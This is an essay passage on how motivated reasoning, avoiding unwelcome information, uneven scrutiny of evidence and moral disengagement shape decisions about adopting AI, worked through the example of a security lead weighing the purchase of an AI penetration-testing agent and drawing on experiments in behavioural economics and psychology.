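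In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants asked for the prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This gap was about 10 points in a version of the study that drew attention to fairness.

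To test whether the participants paid for repayment simply disliked extra reading, Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail. Chan's 2025 preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, specifies this as whether the applicant's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups then almost vanished, and it also faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. The participants paid for repayment seem to have been avoiding information about race and gender in particular. They had some reason to, because when an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two applicants equally.

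This is the closest experimental parallel to the security lead's position, since participants eagerly sought information that served their bonus and avoided information that threatened it, though both were equally easy to get. The effect of the bonus was modest, however. It increased the share of participants who skipped the explanation by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which means that nearly half of those on the fixed bonus also skipped it, even though they had no financial reason to.

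A second experiment of Chan's suggests that people can fail to ask because they don't see what they would do with the answer. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan, with no question of fairness involved, and could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. Chan then gave them a private fact that made the explanation more useful. For example, a borrower had spent a two-year gap in employment earning a professional certificate, so a high-risk rating based on that gap deserved less trust. Participants should then have been willing to pay more for an explanation that would show whether the gap was behind the rating, but they offered 25.6% less. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. A lead who has never worked out a break-even chance of theft is in much the same position as the participants before Chan's walkthrough.

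The loans were real, but no participant stood to gain more than a dollar or so, and none had a career in lending to protect. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when acting fairly costs them less. That suggests a bigger stake would increase avoidance, but results from a one-dollar bonus can't be used to estimate the rate among salaried professionals. A real loan officer could also face a discrimination complaint, which gives them a reason to look that Chan's participants lacked.

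Choosing not to know may not protect a person's reputation. Chan let participants pay to reduce the bonuses of others who had accepted biased recommendations. They imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender influenced the recommendations. Grossman and Hua cite other research finding that not knowing can soften blame, so the lead should not assume that ignorance will bring either more blame or less.

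### What the lead could ask the vendor

The experiments put the choice on a screen, next to a button. The security lead has to think of the question first, and it helps if someone with no interest in the purchase draws up the list. For illustration, suppose it comes out like this:

| Information | Cost of getting it | Did the lead get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price over three years | One email | Yes |
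| Results on a copy of last year's network | Half a day's trial | Yes |
| An existing customer's opinion | One phone call | Yes |
| How many customers' copies criminals have stolen | One email | No |
| Whether the vendor can disable a stolen copy | One question at the demonstration | No |
| How the vendor checks who is buying, and how often it turns buyers away | One email | No |
| Whether the next version depends on new contracts | One question at the demonstration | No |

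The lead has sought all the easily obtained information about the benefits and none about the harm. This pattern is worrying but not conclusive, because vendors volunteer prices and customer testimonials, so a buyer learns about benefits by default and about harms only by asking. Grossman and Hua's evidence on defaults suggests that this alone could make a large difference to what people know. The fairest version of the check therefore counts only information the lead went looking for. Here the lead arranged the trial and made the phone call, so the imbalance remains.

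The answer to the question about thefts could decide whether to buy. In the running example, the lead put the chance of theft at 1 in 500 a year, and the purchase breaks even at 1 in 2,000. Suppose the vendor replies that criminals have taken one copy in 6,000 customer-years, which is the total of the years each customer has held a copy. At 1 in 6,000, the expected loss from theft falls from 400,000 euros to about 33,000. Adding the 100,000 euros for the vendor's future versions gives about 133,000, which is less than the saving. If the vendor instead reports twelve thefts in 6,000 customer-years, the rate matches the lead's estimate and the harm outweighs the saving.

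One theft is weak evidence for a rate, and the vendor may not know about every copy criminals have taken. It also has a reason to understate the risk, because it wants to sell. The lead can ask how the vendor would detect a theft and whether the contract obliges it to report one. If the vendor refuses to answer, the lead still doesn't know, but not by choice, and should probably use a higher figure than they hoped for.

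The answer about disabling stolen copies could change the estimate of the damage from a theft, which the example put at 200 million euros. If the agent runs only on the vendor's servers, there may be no copy at the firm to steal, though someone could still steal the firm's login. The answer about the next version would show whether Budolfson's point about buffers applies to this vendor's fee, and the sales team may well answer if the lead asks.

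People can also avoid facts about what others would accept. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to share $10 with another. The proposer could split it equally, keep $8, or let a coin toss choose between those two divisions. The coin toss favoured proposers on average, and 81% of them thought it fair. They guessed that 76% of receivers would agree, but only 51% did. The security lead may similarly assume that customers would not mind the firm owning a hacking agent, or that the industry's rules allow it. Asking a few customers and reading the rules would take an afternoon, so both belong on the list.

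A lead who is inclined to refuse should fill in the same table, and may find that the gaps are in the evidence for adopting. They might read every report of stolen hacking tools but turn down the free trial, which could have shown that the agent finds holes the specialists missed. The specialists have a reason to skip the trial too. Similarly, a scientist who declines to use a chatbot because of its electricity consumption could look for an estimate of what one query uses and compare it with their other computing. If they have read a good deal about data centres but never looked for that estimate, it goes on their list.

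## Checking whether both sides met the same standard of proof

Asymmetric scrutiny means testing unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. People who want a claim to be true may accept it as soon as it looks possible, but expect a claim they dislike to survive every objection they can think of. So a security lead can ask the right questions about the hacking agent and still reach the conclusion they wanted, because they judge the welcome answers less strictly.

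Suppose the lead has collected four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Favours | What the lead did with it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's case study, in which the agent found 40% more holes than human testers at one client | Buying | Read the summary and accepted it |
| Another customer's account of a year without a theft | Buying | Accepted it over the phone |
| A consultancy's report on three break-ins with stolen agents | Declining | Read the methods, objected that three cases are few and that the consultancy sells human testing, and set it aside |
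| A researcher's estimate that thefts are becoming more common | Declining | Asked for the data, found a month missing and set it aside |

Each objection may be sound, but the case study describes a single client and comes from a company with something to sell, and the customer's account covers one firm for one year. The lead lists every objection they raised against any item and applies each one to all four. They can keep all the evidence, as long as they give similar weight to items of similar quality.

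### Accepting good news sooner

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this habit in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one experiment, students judged another student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Participants who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for something good. Those who disliked him stopped after a few, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, whom Decision Science News quotes.

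In another of their experiments, participants used a paper strip to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters said was linked to later disease. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The experimenters told some participants that an unchanged strip meant good health and others that it meant they had the deficiency. People who got the bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it.

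People in these experiments could fall into this habit without misreading anything, by stopping their search sooner in some cases than in others. That makes it hard to notice in oneself, but it does leave traces. The lead in the example spent a few minutes on the vendor's case study and perhaps an afternoon on the consultancy's report, and can check this in a calendar and an inbox.

### Two sides reading the same file

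Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues looked for the same bias in legal bargaining. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe their first experiment of this design, published in 1995. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, abridged from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without an agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the motorcyclist $30,560, the amount the real judge had awarded. The experimenters converted these sums into a few dollars of real money.

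Before negotiating, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000, so everyone had a reason to be accurate. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the other half learned them after reading it and making their guesses. The first group settled less often. Autor's reasoning for the design is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

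The effect may be smaller than the original suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when participants knew their roles before reading. But the difference was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, shifted most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still call the replication successful. Their data suggest that the whole drop in settlements came from participants weighing the legal arguments in their own favour. A reasonable reading is that the bias exists but is unlikely to prevent settlement in a third of all negotiations.

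A lead can't forget the vendor's offer, but a colleague could read the four pieces of evidence and write down how strong each one is before hearing which way the lead leans. That copies the condition in which participants read the file before they had a side.

#### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. After reading the file, half the pairs got a note saying that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. They were then asked to list the weaknesses in their own case. The other pairs went straight on to guess the award and negotiate.

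| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the list, the motorcyclist's side nearly always expected a larger award than the driver's side did, but with it, either side was about equally likely to expect the larger award.

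In earlier work by Babcock and colleagues, just telling people about the bias had no effect. People who had heard about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. This suggests that awareness training may not be enough, and neither may a lead's own reading about motivated reasoning. Babcock and colleagues also doubt that experience helps, because a negotiator who keeps losing in court can blame unfair judges. They cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers may share the bias.

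The experiment was small, and the note may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see. Hippel and Hoeppner's replication tested the timing of roles, so it doesn't show whether the list would work as well again. But related research supports the approach. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which telling people to "consider the opposite" removed bias in how they took in new information. They also cite the finding by Koriat and colleagues that reasons against an answer lower people's confidence in it.

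The security lead should write the list before estimating c, the expected loss per person, since the students wrote theirs before guessing the award. The list should contain weaknesses in the case for buying, stated as an opponent would state them. For example, "Our only evidence that the agent beats the specialists comes from the vendor" is a real weakness that the lead can address, while "There is always some uncertainty" is useless.

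Choosing comparisons needs the same care. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which districts were comparable, and each tended to choose the ones that helped its case. A lead who says firms like theirs already use such agents should be able to explain how they chose those firms.

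### Adding a motive to Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and a small addition to it shows what a motive does. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If the probability that a claim is true is 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 in its favour. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how probable it would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a motivated reasoner adds one more term:

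log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive

The motive is zero for an impartial person, positive for someone who hopes the claim is true, and negative for someone who hopes it is false. The economist Michael Thaler uses a model of this kind.

Suppose the lead starts with even odds on the claim that hacking agents like this one do serious harm once criminals steal them. The consultancy's report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so an impartial lead would move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If the lead wants the agent and that wish halves the odds, the log odds are 0 + 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The lead will probably still feel open-minded, having moved towards believing in the harm.

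The same motive matters much less when the evidence is very strong. If the likelihood ratio were 100, an impartial lead would reach 99% and the motivated one 98%. This fits Kunda's view that people cannot believe whatever they like. It also suggests that the bias does the most damage where evidence is modest, as it usually is for the harms of new AI systems.

The damage grows if the lead discounts each unwelcome report separately. Suppose the lead reads two reports of equal quality, one three to one for serious harm and one three to one against. An impartial reader who starts at 50% stays there. A lead who also starts at 50%, but counts the unwelcome report at half strength (1.5 instead of 3) and the welcome one in full, ends with odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. After five such pairs the odds are 1 to 32, and the lead puts the chance of serious harm at 3%, even though the ten reports cancel out exactly.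 Extra reading can therefore entrench this kind of bias.

The likelihood ratio also shows that some welcome evidence is weak. The customer in the phone call had gone a year without a theft, but so would 99.8% of customers if the chance of theft were 1 in 500 a year, and 99.98% if it were 1 in 6,000. The ratio between the two percentages is about 1.002, so the call should hardly have changed the lead's mind. The lead accepted it because it was consistent with a low theft rate, without asking whether it was also consistent with a high one.

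### Why a belief alone can't reveal the bias

A colleague who sees only that the lead puts the chance of serious harm at 60% cannot tell how the lead got there. Several routes lead to the same figure:

| Person | Prior odds | Strength they give the report | Effect of motive on the odds | Belief in serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial, trusts the report | 1 to 1 | 3 | none | 75% |
| Wants the agent | 1 to 1 | 3 | halved | 60% |
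| Impartial, finds the report half as convincing | 1 to 1 | 1.5 | none | 60% |
| Impartial, thought serious harm unlikely beforehand | 1 to 2 | 3 | none | 60% |

The person who finds the report half as convincing may have good reasons, such as having seen the same consultancy exaggerate before. But the motive may also affect the other columns. Someone who wants the agent could come to distrust the consultancy because they want it, and would then look exactly like an impartial sceptic.

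The same difficulty applies to asymmetric scrutiny. Edwards and Smith (1996) start from the widely accepted idea that people examine arguments more closely when the arguments conflict with their beliefs. People can do this without wanting a particular conclusion. A doctor who gets a surprising result from a healthy patient is right to repeat the test. Some participants who got the bad saliva result may have reasonably thought that healthy young people seldom have enzyme deficiencies.

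Researchers on political bias have argued for years about how to identify motivated reasoning. In 2019 James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed research on climate change and concluded that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning would look the same if people wanted accurate beliefs but disagreed about which sources were credible. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related criticism of experiments that show supporters of different parties the same facts. The supporters differ in their prior beliefs as well as their wishes, so a difference in their reactions doesn't show that their wishes caused it. The political scientist Andrew Little has since analyzed the problem formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*.

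These arguments show that a disputed belief, even a convenient one, is poor evidence that a particular person is biased, though motivated reasoning may still be common. A critic who says "you would think that, you're saving 200,000 euros" has given a reason to check the lead's reasoning but hasn't found a mistake in it.

### Designs that can isolate the motive

Random assignment is the simplest solution. The bargaining experiments randomly chose who played the motorcyclist, so the two groups held the same beliefs on average before they read the file. Any systematic difference in their guesses had to come from the role. Chan's experiment with loan officers assigned bonuses at random for the same reason. Nobody can randomly assign a financial stake to a real security lead, so checking a real purchase takes a different method.

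In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) isolated motive even when people already held strong opinions. Participants answered factual questions, on topics such as crime or immigration, by giving their median guess, the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and they judged how likely the source was to be truthful.

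Suppose the source is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that always states the opposite. A participant who has given a true median thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher. The truthful source would say "higher" when the answer is higher, and the lying source would say it when the answer is lower, so each would say it 50% of the time. The message is equally likely from either source, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and an impartial person should learn nothing about the source. The logarithms of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio are both zero, which leaves only the motive. If people put the chance that the source is truthful at 60% when the message suits their politics, the motive has multiplied their odds by 1.5.

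Thaler found politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The design depends on participants reporting their medians accurately. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher should put a 60% chance on a message saying "higher" being true, even without any political motive. Careless guesses would add noise, but they would explain the result only if they leaned toward each person's politics.

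The lead can borrow the idea. They write down a median for the yearly chance that criminals steal the firm's copy, say 1 in 500. Before opening an analysis from a firm they have never dealt with, they write down how reliable they would find it if it gave a somewhat higher figure, and if it gave a somewhat lower one. The two answers should be about the same. If the lead would trust the lower figure more, either 1 in 500 was not really their median or they are hoping for a particular result. This test is rougher than Thaler's because real analysts are neither perfectly truthful nor perfectly wrong, but it takes only five minutes.

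#### Reading the same table about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025) used a different method in an experiment on AI itself, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*. They showed German adults small tables of results and asked which of two systems had done better. In one table, about parking permits, the first row had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 who were not, and the second had 202 satisfied and 41 who were not. The second row is better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, but a quick glance suggests the opposite because the first row has more satisfied applicants.

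Some respondents saw figures with neutral labels, "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Others saw the same figures labelled as the work of specialised clerks and of an AI system, with the AI label on the better results for some and on the worse results for others. With neutral labels, attitudes to AI made no difference to who answered correctly. With AI labels, respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely than those who saw neutral labels to choose the correct answer when their attitudes strongly favoured it, and more than 20 points less likely when their attitudes ran strongly against it.

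The pattern was similar for the safety of self-driving cars. For a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, unwelcome results lowered respondents' accuracy, but welcome ones did not raise it. Support for stricter regulation had much less influence than general feelings about AI, and had a clear effect only in the prisoner case. The two studies had 1,692 and 2,464 respondents.

Asymmetric scrutiny could explain the result. A glance at the counts gives the wrong answer. A person who dislikes AI can stop there if the clerks have more satisfied applicants, but if the AI row has the larger number, that person has a reason to work out the percentages and discover that the clerks did better. AI enthusiasts would do the reverse.

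Prior belief could also play a part, because people who dislike AI probably expect it to perform badly, and the experimenters couldn't assign attitudes at random. Hemesath and Tepe accept that respondents may have treated the table as a claim from a source they had reason to doubt, and suggest varying the source. But the question asked which system did better according to the figures shown. Someone can think a table is wrong and still read it correctly, so misreading it is harder to excuse than disbelieving it.

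The respondents had feelings about AI but little to gain from it, so the study doesn't show how much a financial stake would add. It does support hiding the names as a precaution. Whoever prepares the evidence for the lead's decision can replace "the agent" and "the specialists" with A and B, ask someone else which performed better and by how much, and then restore the names.

### Why experts and the public disagree about AI

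AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts, identified mainly through conference programmes. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally. A 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues also found researchers more positive than the public, although the two groups shared many worries, such as disinformation.

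Experts know more about the technology, and they also earn their living from it. In terms of the model, they may start from different prior odds, find the evidence stronger or weaker, or have a motive to play down the risks. People who already expected AI to do good were also more likely to choose it as a career. All of these explanations predict the same gap, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

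Among the experts in the Pew survey, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. These men and women share a profession and much the same technical knowledge, so neither expertise nor a career in AI can fully explain how people judge it. University researchers were less confident than experts in private companies that firms would develop AI responsibly. Financial interest could explain this difference, but so could a tendency for people who distrust companies to work elsewhere.

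Among experts, 56% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as were 58% of the public. This is the opposite of what I would expect if self-interest shaped the experts' views. But people can overrate the benefits of their own field and still want rules for it, particularly if they think the rules will bind others.

Knowledge doesn't remove the problem either. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicised topics, reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better at making correct judgements that went against their existing positions. But on some topics, higher ability went with more motivated reasoning. Complex topics also produced more of it than simple ones, and the risks of AI are a complex topic.

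A survey could better separate experts' knowledge from their self-interest by asking for forecasts that can be scored later, such as the number of translators in work in 2030. Experts who know more should forecast more accurately than the public, while those who are merely hopeful should err toward optimism. Pollsters could also look for people who understand AI well but earn no income from it, though they would find few. Until then, a lead should assume that an AI engineer who offers reassurance is well informed but also has a stake in the answer, and should ask for the engineer's reasons and check them.

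The public has interests too. Someone who expects AI to take their job has a motive to find evidence of its harms convincing, so pollsters cannot treat the average citizen as a neutral standard for judging experts.

### Critics with something to lose

An essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, from a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, argues that anxiety and anger lead many academics, writers and artists to accept weak arguments against AI that they would otherwise reject. AI threatens their income and also their status, because it could make the knowledge and skill they are known for easy to come by. Opposing AI can also signal loyalty to one's social group, so people whose work is safe may oppose it too. The essay quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

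Their clearest example is the environment. They estimate that one text query uses 0.3 to 3 watt-hours of energy, and that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does in a year. A scientist who refuses to use a chatbot for environmental reasons but streams films every evening is probably not holding both to the same standard. They also note that data centres had existed for decades before people objected to them on environmental grounds, and that these objections began after AI had angered people for other reasons.

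The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. AI has also led companies to build data centres faster, so objections could have grown because the problem grew. And the essay offers no data on how critics reason. Its case for bias rests on who the critics are and on its judgement that some of their arguments are poor. The identification problem applies to critics as much as to executives.

The same check applies to the essay's own evidence. The authors criticise the confidence of predictions that AI will increase emissions, then cite an International Energy Agency report's forecast that AI will cut emissions in other sectors by three to four times what its data centres emit. This forecast also depends on its models' assumptions and deserves the same scrutiny as the pessimistic ones. To their credit, the authors conclude only that nobody knows the net long-term effect.

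Kumar and colleagues say that a biased critic may still be right, and that people whose institutions AI is changing often know most about the damage. The specialists who do penetration tests for the security lead's firm have a motive to exaggerate the agent's faults, because they stand to lose the contract, but they also know which holes automated tools tend to miss. If they say that the agent overlooks flaws in the firm's payment system, the lead can check this without having to trust them, by planting such a flaw in a test copy and seeing whether the agent finds it.

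### People who approve of their own bias

People don't always want to be impartial, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do and that they fail without noticing. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo asked people what others ought to believe in everyday situations where the evidence conflicted with a moral obligation. For example, someone might have evidence that a friend has committed a crime but feel obliged to give the friend the benefit of the doubt. Participants required more evidence for morally risky beliefs than for morally beneficial ones. Sometimes they also treated the moral value of a belief as a reason for holding it, apart from the evidence.

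They then tested whether people judge themselves the same way. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) first asked American participants about beliefs such as whether God exists, whether karma is real and whether genetically modified food is safe. People felt justified in holding some beliefs they thought morally good, even when they also thought they lacked evidence for them. Later experiments induced morally motivated reasoning, and participants noticed the influence of their moral concerns but still rated their reasoning as ideal. People usually see more bias in others than in themselves, but that difference disappeared here.

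This is an exception to Kunda's illusion of objectivity, and it probably matters for AI because people on both sides believe they are protecting someone. A scientist who refuses chatbots to defend artists may admit to demanding very little proof that AI harms them. A hospital's security lead may accept thin evidence for the agent because criminals have attacked hospitals and patients are at risk. Pointing out the bias to either of them will achieve little, since they already know about it and approve. Neither study was about decisions to adopt AI, though. It is unclear how many people would defend a bias that mainly saved their employer money, and most would probably look for a moral reason first.

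It is better to consider how bad a mistake would be when making the decision than when estimating the probability of harm. Suppose that buying a harmful agent would be nine times as bad as turning down a harmless one. If p is the probability that the agent is harmful, buying has an expected loss of 9p and declining has an expected loss of 1 − p, so declining is better whenever p is above 10%. A cautious lead can therefore insist on strong evidence of safety without doubting honest reports that the agent is safe. A lead who also raises p because theft would be terrible counts the same harm twice. Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad would use a threshold of 50%, but should still agree with the cautious lead about p if they have the same evidence.

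The method makes hidden standards easier to see. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence with arguments people made against action on tobacco in 1965 and on climate change in 1990. In each case, people said the science was too uncertain to justify doing anything yet. A high standard could be right if regulating too early would do far more damage than regulating too late. But anyone who demands it should have to argue that this is so, and should say what evidence would be enough.

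Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. Waiting for proof before making rules can also prevent anyone from collecting it, since requiring companies to disclose more is one way to get it. They report that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. That is a good reason for readers to check the article's standard of proof, although some people without industry ties make the same argument.

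The same requirement can apply to the security lead. If the lead set aside the report on three break-ins because it was not proof, they should write down what would have counted as proof and whether the vendor's case study meets that standard.

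## Sorting the justifications people give

A security lead can estimate the harm carefully, find the missing facts and weigh the evidence evenly, and still conclude that the harm is no concern of theirs. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement, meaning the ways people exempt their conduct from their own standards. In Bandura's account, people behave well partly because they would otherwise think badly of themselves, but this restrains them only when they apply their standards to what they are doing. A lead who believes it is wrong to help criminals can keep that belief and still buy the hacking agent if they don't see the purchase as helping criminals.

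People can do this by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, the harm, or the people who suffer it. The table gives examples from the lead's decision.

| Mechanism | What the lead might say | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Hospitals depend on us, so we need this." | Ask whether the good purpose requires this purchase |
| Euphemism | "It's a validation platform." | Describe what the product does: it breaks into networks |
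| Favourable comparison | "Some firms run these agents with no supervision." | Compare it with the real alternative, which is rehiring the specialists |
| Shifting responsibility | "The vendor decides who gets a copy." | List what the lead controls |
| Spreading responsibility | "Two thousand firms already own one." | Estimate the harm that this purchase adds |
| Minimising consequences | "It's five cents a person." | Multiply by the number of people |
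| Discounting victims | "They're only consumer accounts." | Imagine saying it to an account holder |
| Blaming victims | "Firms that don't patch are asking for it." | Check who loses the money, which may be customers who had no say |

An argument can fit one of these categories and still be right. Protecting hospital patients would be a good reason to buy the agent if it found more holes than the specialists do. In the running example it only matches them, so patients are equally safe either way, and the saving is the only reason to buy the agent.

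People who refuse AI can use the same mechanisms. A hospital interpreter who opposes machine translation may say that patients can always wait for a human, which plays down the harm of waiting.

### What AI users say

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at one American university between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most complained about them. To justify their continued use, 33 said they used AI only for certain tasks, usually tedious ones where mistakes mattered little. Efficiency came up in 29 interviews, institutional demands such as workload in 17, and the behaviour of peers in 15. The interviewers asked everyone what their friends and peers used AI for, which may have prompted some of the remarks about peers.

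Efficiency explains why someone wants the tool, but like the lead's 200,000 euros, it is a benefit and doesn't show that the harm is acceptable. Confining AI to certain tasks can reduce harm to others, but only if the person chooses the limits with that harm in mind. The students' limits mostly protected their own skills, privacy and reputations.

Viana and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which the AI fails, the user finds a way to limit the damage, and the user then justifies the remaining risk until another failure makes them reconsider. One doctoral student had let ChatGPT write so much code that they forgot how to set up a basic data table, and then cut back. Harm to strangers would rarely set off this cycle. Nine of the 36 students mentioned environmental concerns, but a prompt uses electricity whether the answer is good or bad, so the user sees no failure that would make them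 reconsider the environmental harm.

Nine of the 15 students who spoke English as a foreign language also justified using AI by saying it gave them a fairer chance in a system that publishes mainly in English. One of them, a native speaker of Burmese, put screenshots of their ChatGPT use in the methods section of a paper and defended this to sceptical professors. The student is now helping to write a departmental policy on disclosing AI use. Someone who openly gives a reason to the people most likely to object probably believes it, though they could still be wrong.

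The participants were volunteers from one university, and interviews only reveal reasons that people can put into words. Most of the downsides they described also fell on themselves, so the study is better evidence of how people excuse a risk to their own skills than of how they excuse harm to others.

#### Students who broke the rules

Students who hand in AI-written work may be breaking a rule, so they have more to excuse. Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *It's OK Because*, interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities about using AI in their writing assignments, and compared their answers with their chat logs. They found 23 rationalisations and grouped them into six classes. The match to Bandura's list in the last column of the table is only rough, because the researchers built their classes from the interviews.

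| Class | Number of rationalisations | Example | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victimless behaviour | 2 | Copying from AI robs no human author | Minimising consequences |
| Minimal AI contribution | 3 | The assignment was only busywork | Minimising consequences |
| Contribution beforehand | 3 | The ideas were mine | None |
| Contribution afterwards | 4 | I reworded the text | None |
| Responsibility denial | 6 | Everyone does it | Shifting or spreading responsibility |
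| Perceived benefit | 5 | I still learned the material | Moral justification |

The most common rationalisation was that the assignment was busywork. The claim that nobody suffers looks weak given that another participant complained that classmates got higher grades for generated work they hadn't checked. This harm is spread over many people, since each generated essay makes honest students look slightly worse.

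The two classes without a match in Bandura's list concern credit. Students who gave these justifications treated the work as their own because they had supplied the idea or edited the result. But one student also said that any plagiarism in the text was the AI's. Kim and colleagues observe that students claim ownership when the output earns credit and distance themselves from it when it causes trouble. The lead can check for this by asking who would get the credit if the agent found a serious hole. If the lead would, it is hard to see why the vendor should take all the blame for damage.

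During the interviews, 15 of the 20 students moved from one reason to another, sometimes contradicting themselves. One called breaking an explicit ban on AI "definitely unethical, even though I still do it", then said that some classes didn't matter much, and then that wanting to learn something made it more ethical. Some admitted that they hadn't thought about the morality of using AI until the interviewer asked. The reasons they then gave can't have guided their earlier choices, though they may still be good reasons.

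People's actions can show whether they believe the reasons they give. Some students who said that rewording AI text made it their own still ran their drafts through AI detectors before handing them in. This could be a sign of guilt, but an honest student might also do it because detectors make mistakes. An innocent explanation is harder to find when a security lead leaves the agent's record of theft out of the memo to the board.

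Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Theoharakis and others in which moral disengagement predicted AI misconduct among business students in Britain, more strongly when the students found AI useful. This fits the idea that a larger benefit gives people more reason to disengage. However, some students may have cheated first and adopted the excuses afterwards, which a correlation can't rule out.

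### When a true reason is a convenient one

Many of these reasons are true. Some assignments are busywork, and criminals do use AI hacking tools. But in Kunda's account, a motivated person's facts can all be true, so a fact-check might find no errors in what the lead tells the board. To detect the bias, the lead has to ask whether they would accept the same fact as a good enough reason in another case.

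One way to test a justification is to ask whether the person giving it would accept it from someone whose conduct they dislike. Suppose the lead's reason for buying a hacking agent is that attackers already have similar tools. As a general rule, this would allow anyone to buy one if attackers have something like it. The lead then imagines a rival firm they consider reckless giving the same reason for the same purchase. If they would object, they need to name a difference between the two firms. Perhaps their own firm will keep its copy on an isolated machine and the rival won't. That difference matters because it lowers the chance of theft, but then the isolated machine justifies the purchase much more than the claim about attackers does. The lead can now check whether the machine is in the budget. If the only difference they can name is their own good intentions, they should drop the reason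 or accept it from the rival too.

One student in the study by Viana and colleagues would have failed this test. They called AI "inherently bad" because it makes people rely on it, but said their own growing reliance was no different from relying on the grammar checker Grammarly. They also argued that if they didn't use AI, somebody else would. This replacement argument needs its own test because it is sometimes correct.

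The test can mislead in two ways. People may reject a good argument because they dislike whoever makes it, so the lead should also imagine hearing it from someone they admire and check that their answer is the same. The test can also mislead if the disliked person has the same stake as the lead, because people in one trade may readily accept each other's excuses. It is better to pick someone whose conduct harms the lead. For example, a lead who dismisses a loss of five cents per person could imagine a company that fills a shopping site with machine-written reviews and says that each one does almost no damage.

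The specialists who oppose the purchase should take the test as well. They may say that AI tools are too dangerous to buy because criminals could steal them, but most providers of threat-led testing in the CREST research already used AI. If these specialists use it too, they should explain why the risk of theft counts against the client's tools and not their own.

### Letting the AI take the blame

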